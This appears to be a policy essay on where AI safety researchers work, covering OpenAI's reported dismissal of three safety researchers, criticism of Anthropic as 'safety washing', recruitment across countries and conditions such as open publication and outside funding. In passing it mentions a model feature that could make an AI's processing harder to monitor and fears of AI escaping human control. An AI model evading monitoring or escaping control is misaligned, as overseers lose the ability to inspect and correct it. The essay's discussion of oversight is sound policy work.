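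OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the suspected leak concerned "opaque recurrence" in the company's Astra model, a feature that could make the model's processing harder to monitor. The three deny the leak.

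OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the leaders wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

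Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in. He said a manager told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no specifics and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

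Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers cannot support their account with any messages that have disappeared. Both accounts may be partly true. The three could have broken a rule meant to protect a trade secret, and that secret could have been exactly what an outside evaluator needed to know. Whether people can still read a model's reasoning depends on the model's design, which is also what rivals would most like to copy. Anthropic has a similar restriction. Its staff may share most things with METR, but not model architectures.

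The law does little to help employees in this position. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in 2024 that one of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI smarter than people. He says OpenAI actually fired him for taking security concerns to the board. The company can also restrain safety staff without dismissing anyone. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI disbanded one safety team in 2024, moved the head of another to different work, and later spread that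 team's duties across the company.

But OpenAI's safety staff have had some influence. Days before the dismissals, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. It also said it agreed with the three researchers' main requests, which were to keep models monitorable, let in outside auditors and protect open discussion. Later in October it announced it had run a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Outside scrutiny therefore continued after the dismissals, although the researchers had feared it would end.

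Their effect on the remaining staff may matter more. Wang worried that employees would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. An evaluator inside the company can read the logs but relies on staff to explain them. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi called this a key early test because it would require more of the company than agreeing with general principles.

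### Restraint or credibility

Safety staff might make a racing company more careful, or they might make it look more trustworthy than it is and so help it race. Critics of Anthropic think the second effect is stronger. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a short statement that concludes "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed it at first (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), and within a week it had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026).

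The signers mainly object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They also accuse the company of weakening its safety promises, chiefly by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports their claim that the company's reputation for safety wins over investors, employees and the public.

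Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), from Brazil, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. It reports that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of resisting bills in California and New York, but describes a more mixed record. In 2024, Anthropic said the benefits of California's SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs but did not formally support the bill, and in 2025 it publicly backed SB 53. The center replies that Anthropic supports only rules it can already meet.

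Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, denied that dropping the pause commitment was a U-turn. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson claimed that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In a reply to another critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed choices that cost the company money, including holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, strict filters on biology questions and a conflict with the Defense Department over how it may use Claude. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices were costly but thought that circumstances had forced some of them.

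The signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Supporters of faster AI development signed alongside people who want to stop it, so the signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic but not that they agree on what it should do. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who has also criticised the company, thought the text was too strong. Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or funding, which, if true, means that safety researchers can depend on a company without working for it.

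The two sides disagree about whether a company's safety staff reduce risk more than they add to it. If the staff reduce the risk from the company's models by 10%, but their presence attracts enough customers, investors and recruits to raise that risk by more than about 11%, they increase the risk overall. Nobody has measured either effect.

The oldest evidence comes from OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reported in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Amodei, who then worked on safety there, wanted larger language models partly so that people could give them meaningful feedback. He argued for scaling them up as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. This led to GPT-3, which prompted many similar projects at other companies. His group believed that others would soon have done the same, but Hao concluded that few companies would have paid for it before ChatGPT succeeded. If she is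 right, concern for safety made the race among AI companies start sooner.

A developer's sincere concern about safety doesn't settle whether concentrating expertise is right. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. He quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the staff's concern is genuine but argued that a worried company that builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. The activist Holly Elmore calls this "safety washing" in *Anthropic delenda est*.

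Frank employees can have the same effect. Six weeks after Evan Hubinger publicly warned that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the company published a report on its public benefit whose first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", according to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Tolerating such statements makes a company look honest, and the tolerance is real, but it doesn't mean the company has slowed down. A better test is whether safety staff have stopped something the company wanted to do. OpenAI's halted Astra rollout passes that test. Anthropic's strongest example is its four-month wait before releasing Mythos.

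### Other countries

Some advocates want to draw Chinese researchers to the United States. The researchers might be better off there, since the pay and equipment are good. But the advocates want them mainly because China would lose them, and an honest recruiter would have to tell the researchers that.

Health services have faced a similar problem. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with critical shortages. The code leaves health workers free to emigrate, since stopping them would violate their right to leave their country. AI safety organisations could similarly accept applicants from anywhere but not actively recruit from a country's only safety group. They could also pay researchers to work where they already live.

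Self-interest is also a reason not to bring China's best safety researchers to California, because doing so would probably make an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach and to keep. Such an agreement needs experts on both sides who can check compliance and explain the danger to their own leaders. In Gan's model, a pause also lasts longer when both countries do the same amount of safety research.

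### One community's outlook

Much of the money and many of the early recruits for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often emphasises risks to humanity's survival. Researchers who study harms that AI already causes have long objected to that emphasis. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, said that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction takes attention away from military AI that already helps to kill people, and that companies find extinction a more comfortable subject.

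AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from the two fields and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Concentrating talent and money in either field would probably widen the gap.

Biology offers evidence that a dominant group can keep new ideas out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists while they were alive. AI safety is younger and has few settled methods, so the harm may be even greater if everyone learns from the same mentors.

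If almost every AI expert worked on safety, it would also be harder to find neutral judges of when a limit could end, because most of the people deciding would have jobs that depended on the danger continuing.

### The case for concentration

The strongest defence of concentrating safety talent is that most people would presumably want more of the best researchers working to prevent an AI catastrophe. If advanced AI causes one, it will harm billions of people who had no say in building it. Leaving recruitment to the market also concentrates talent, because researchers are already gathering in a few companies to make AI more capable.

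Researchers are free to stay where they are, and one who hears an argument for moving, checks it and changes jobs is using that freedom. Other professions go further and forbid their members to do certain work. The American Medical Association's code of ethics prohibits doctors from taking part in executions. In 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, after an inquiry found that some of its officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's ethics rules loose.

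These professions had a much clearer target, though. Psychologists could refuse to take part in interrogations and go on treating patients, while the same AI research may help both a weapon-maker and a cancer researcher. AI researchers also disagree about how great the danger is, so a rule against capabilities work would impose one side's view on the other. And students who lose their professor still have a complaint, even if the professor chose freely to move.

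The defence is therefore convincing when recruiters openly persuade people to leave capabilities work. It is much weaker when a frontier developer hires evaluators, government testers or professors, because the public then loses some of the people who could tell it whether the developer is safe.

### Conditions that make concentration easier to justify

Open publication is the most useful condition, because it lets other people use and criticise the work no matter where the researchers are based. It should cover unwelcome results as well as new techniques. Some findings, such as ways to get round a safeguard, should go first to the people who can fix the problem.

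Researchers also need to be able to leave and speak. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had barred former staff from criticising it, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Current staff need written rules on what they may tell evaluators, a written explanation if they lose their jobs, and someone outside the company who can review the decision. The reviewer could see evidence that the company will not publish, which would have helped both sides in October.

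Nowhere can researchers combine full access with full independence.

| Employer | Who can stop the work | Main source of money | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Its managers | Customers and investors | Company approval, above all for model designs |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | The developer, by ending access | Donors, in METR's case | Agreed redactions |
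| Government institute | Ministers or senior officials | Taxpayers | Official secrecy and agreements with developers |
| University | Rarely anyone, for a tenured professor | Grants, some from companies | Little access to unreleased models |

Spreading safety researchers across all four is therefore safer than gathering them in any one, even if they would get more done in the one with the best access.

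Outside funding matters most for people who might have to disagree with their employer. A $7 million fund could pay 20 dismissed researchers for a year at $350,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's range for senior engineers. The fund would need several donors, because wealthy supporters of AI safety often have a stake in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the field's largest donors, was an early investor in Anthropic.
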